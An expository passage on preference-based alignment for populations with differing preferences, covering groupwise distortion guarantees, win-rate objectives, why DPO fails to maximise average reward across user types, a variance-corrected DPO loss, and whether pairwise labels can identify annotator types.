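A policy can serve the whole population well and a particular group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) considers chatbots that have some information about each user, such as their settings or past conversations, and can answer different people differently. The developer lists the groups in advance, and a user may belong to several.

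Overlapping groups make this difficult. Training one policy per group would give a user in two groups conflicting policies, while training one per combination of groups could require up to 1,024 policies for ten groups, each with little data. Brodkey and colleagues propose GLHF, a method that maintains a policy for each group, combines the ones that apply to the current user, and updates them from that user's single comparison. They prove that, with enough data, every group gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the population. The data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, that group's distortion approaches 1.

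In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning. Those groups got roughly 93% and 78% of the utility that each group's best single policy would have provided. The researchers simulated the comparisons from the ratings, so the test doesn't show how the method would perform with a full language model and real annotators.

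#### Win rate instead of utility

Nobody observes utilities, so Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue for judging a policy with a measure based on what preference data contain. For a fixed prompt, response and opponent, they require the measure to increase with the probability that annotators prefer the response. When any of the three varies, the measure must weight each case by its frequency.

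They prove that the only measures that meet both requirements are averages of h(P(y ≻ y')) over prompts, the policy's responses and the opponent's responses, where h is any increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the average is the ordinary win rate. The proof is persuasive if one accepts the requirements, but it doesn't determine h or the opponent, and in a cycle, which response has the highest win rate depends on the opponent.

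Zhang and Ranganath classify both RLHF and Nash learning as methods that optimise some form of win rate. DPO isn't one, because a lower DPO loss doesn't imply a higher win rate. The loss depends on pairs in a fixed dataset, so a policy can agree with the annotators on every pair and still mostly produce worse responses that aren't in the dataset.

In their experiments, however, methods that optimise win rate did worse than the theory suggests, because they were hard to optimise. How well the optimisation went predicted performance better than the choice of objective did. They recommend running such methods several times with different random seeds and, for DPO, using measured win rates to choose which saved version of the policy to keep.

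### Not pooling preferences

The cycle in the three-response example comes from pooling 20 people's rankings, each of which is consistent. A system with access to each person's ranking could give all 20 their first choice. With a single policy for everyone, 40% get their first choice if the policy always gives y1 or always gives y3, and 36% do on average under the Nash policy.

This doesn't help with a person whose own preferences cycle. A developer may also still need one policy for all users. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, mention two reasons: the user's type may be unknown, and a shared standard may be more important than individual taste on matters of truth or safety.

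They propose that a common policy maximise the average of the types' rewards. Since an average gives each response one number, it can't produce a cycle. They also prove that a weighted sum of rewards, plus a constant, is essentially the only workable way to combine them. Choices reveal each type's rewards only up to a constant, and other rules can give different answers when that constant changes. For example, if one type has rewards of 2 for y1 and 0 for y2, and another has 0 and 1, maximising the lowest reward gives a tie. Adding 3 to both of the first type's rewards changes none of its choices, but the rule now selects y2.

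#### What DPO does with several types of user

DPO doesn't maximise the average reward. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user, who follow the Bradley–Terry model with these rewards for summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

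Medium has the lowest average reward. But types B and C both prefer it to long, and types A and C prefer it to short, so it wins 50.3% of comparisons with each. At β = τ = 0.1 and with a uniform reference, the policies differ sharply:

| Policy | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for average reward | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| DPO | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| Nash policy, no penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |

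The pooled preferences in this example fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A reward can therefore reproduce every preference probability and still rank the responses differently from the average of people's own rewards. Following majority preferences widens the difference here, because medium is the Condorcet winner.

Shirali and colleagues also analysed a survey in which the Pew Research Center asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for three political groups. Ranking the answers by average reward put "not at all likely" first, while ranking them by average win rate put "not too likely" first, although it was each group's second or third choice. A modest change in how often the answers appeared as opponents changed which one ranked first by win rate.

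#### What DPO would need to know

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. The true preference probability is the average of the probabilities implied by each user type's reward gap, but DPO wrongly treats it as the probability implied by the average gap. For long against medium, the average gap is 1/3, which would imply that 58.3% of users prefer long, whereas the true figure is 49.7%.

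They propose a correction that adds a term for disagreement to DPO's prediction:

σ(g) + (α/2) × σ''(g) × V

Here g is the gap in implicit reward, σ'' is the second derivative of the logistic function, and V is the variance of the reward gap across types. Ordinary DPO has α = 0, and the theory suggests α = 1. For long against medium, V is 3.56, and setting α = 1 lowers the prediction from 58.3% to 51.1%, which is much closer to the truth. In the paper's experiments, larger values of α made the correction more effective.

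Estimating V requires some information about annotators, because anonymous labels don't show whether the same people hold strong views. Matching each comparison with another that the same person labelled is enough, even without knowing who that person is.

If every type labels every pair, DPO-style training can recover the average-reward policy exactly, but only by discarding most of the data. Shirali and colleagues' loss uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. In the summary example, all three types choose the long summary 6.9% of the time and the medium one 2.5% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of these rates is 1, exactly three times the average reward gap, because the logarithm of the product of the types' odds is the sum of their reward gaps. The loss ignores the other 91% of comparisons, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss of this kind can use them and still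 reach the right policy. Using all the data requires a separate reward model for each type, which gives up the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

#### Finding the types

Developers seldom know which type an annotator belongs to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes extensions of DPO that try to infer it by alternating between estimating the types from the labels and training a policy for each type. It also reports an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that pairwise labels may not be enough to infer the types. Raheja and Pochhi make the stronger claim that pairwise preferences can't identify the types and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

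Two populations can have the same pairwise preferences but different compromise responses. In population A, half the annotators rank the responses y1, y2, y3 and half rank them y3, y2, y1. In population B, half rank them y2, y1, y3 and half rank them y3, y1, y2. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but the compromise that everyone ranks second is y2 in A and y1 in B. A full ranking from each annotator would distinguish the two populations.

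An even split may not indicate types. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that forcing annotators to choose one response can hide other judgments, such as indifference. Two opposed factions and a population that sees no difference can produce the same labels. Separate policies would help the factions but would only fit noise in the indifferent population.
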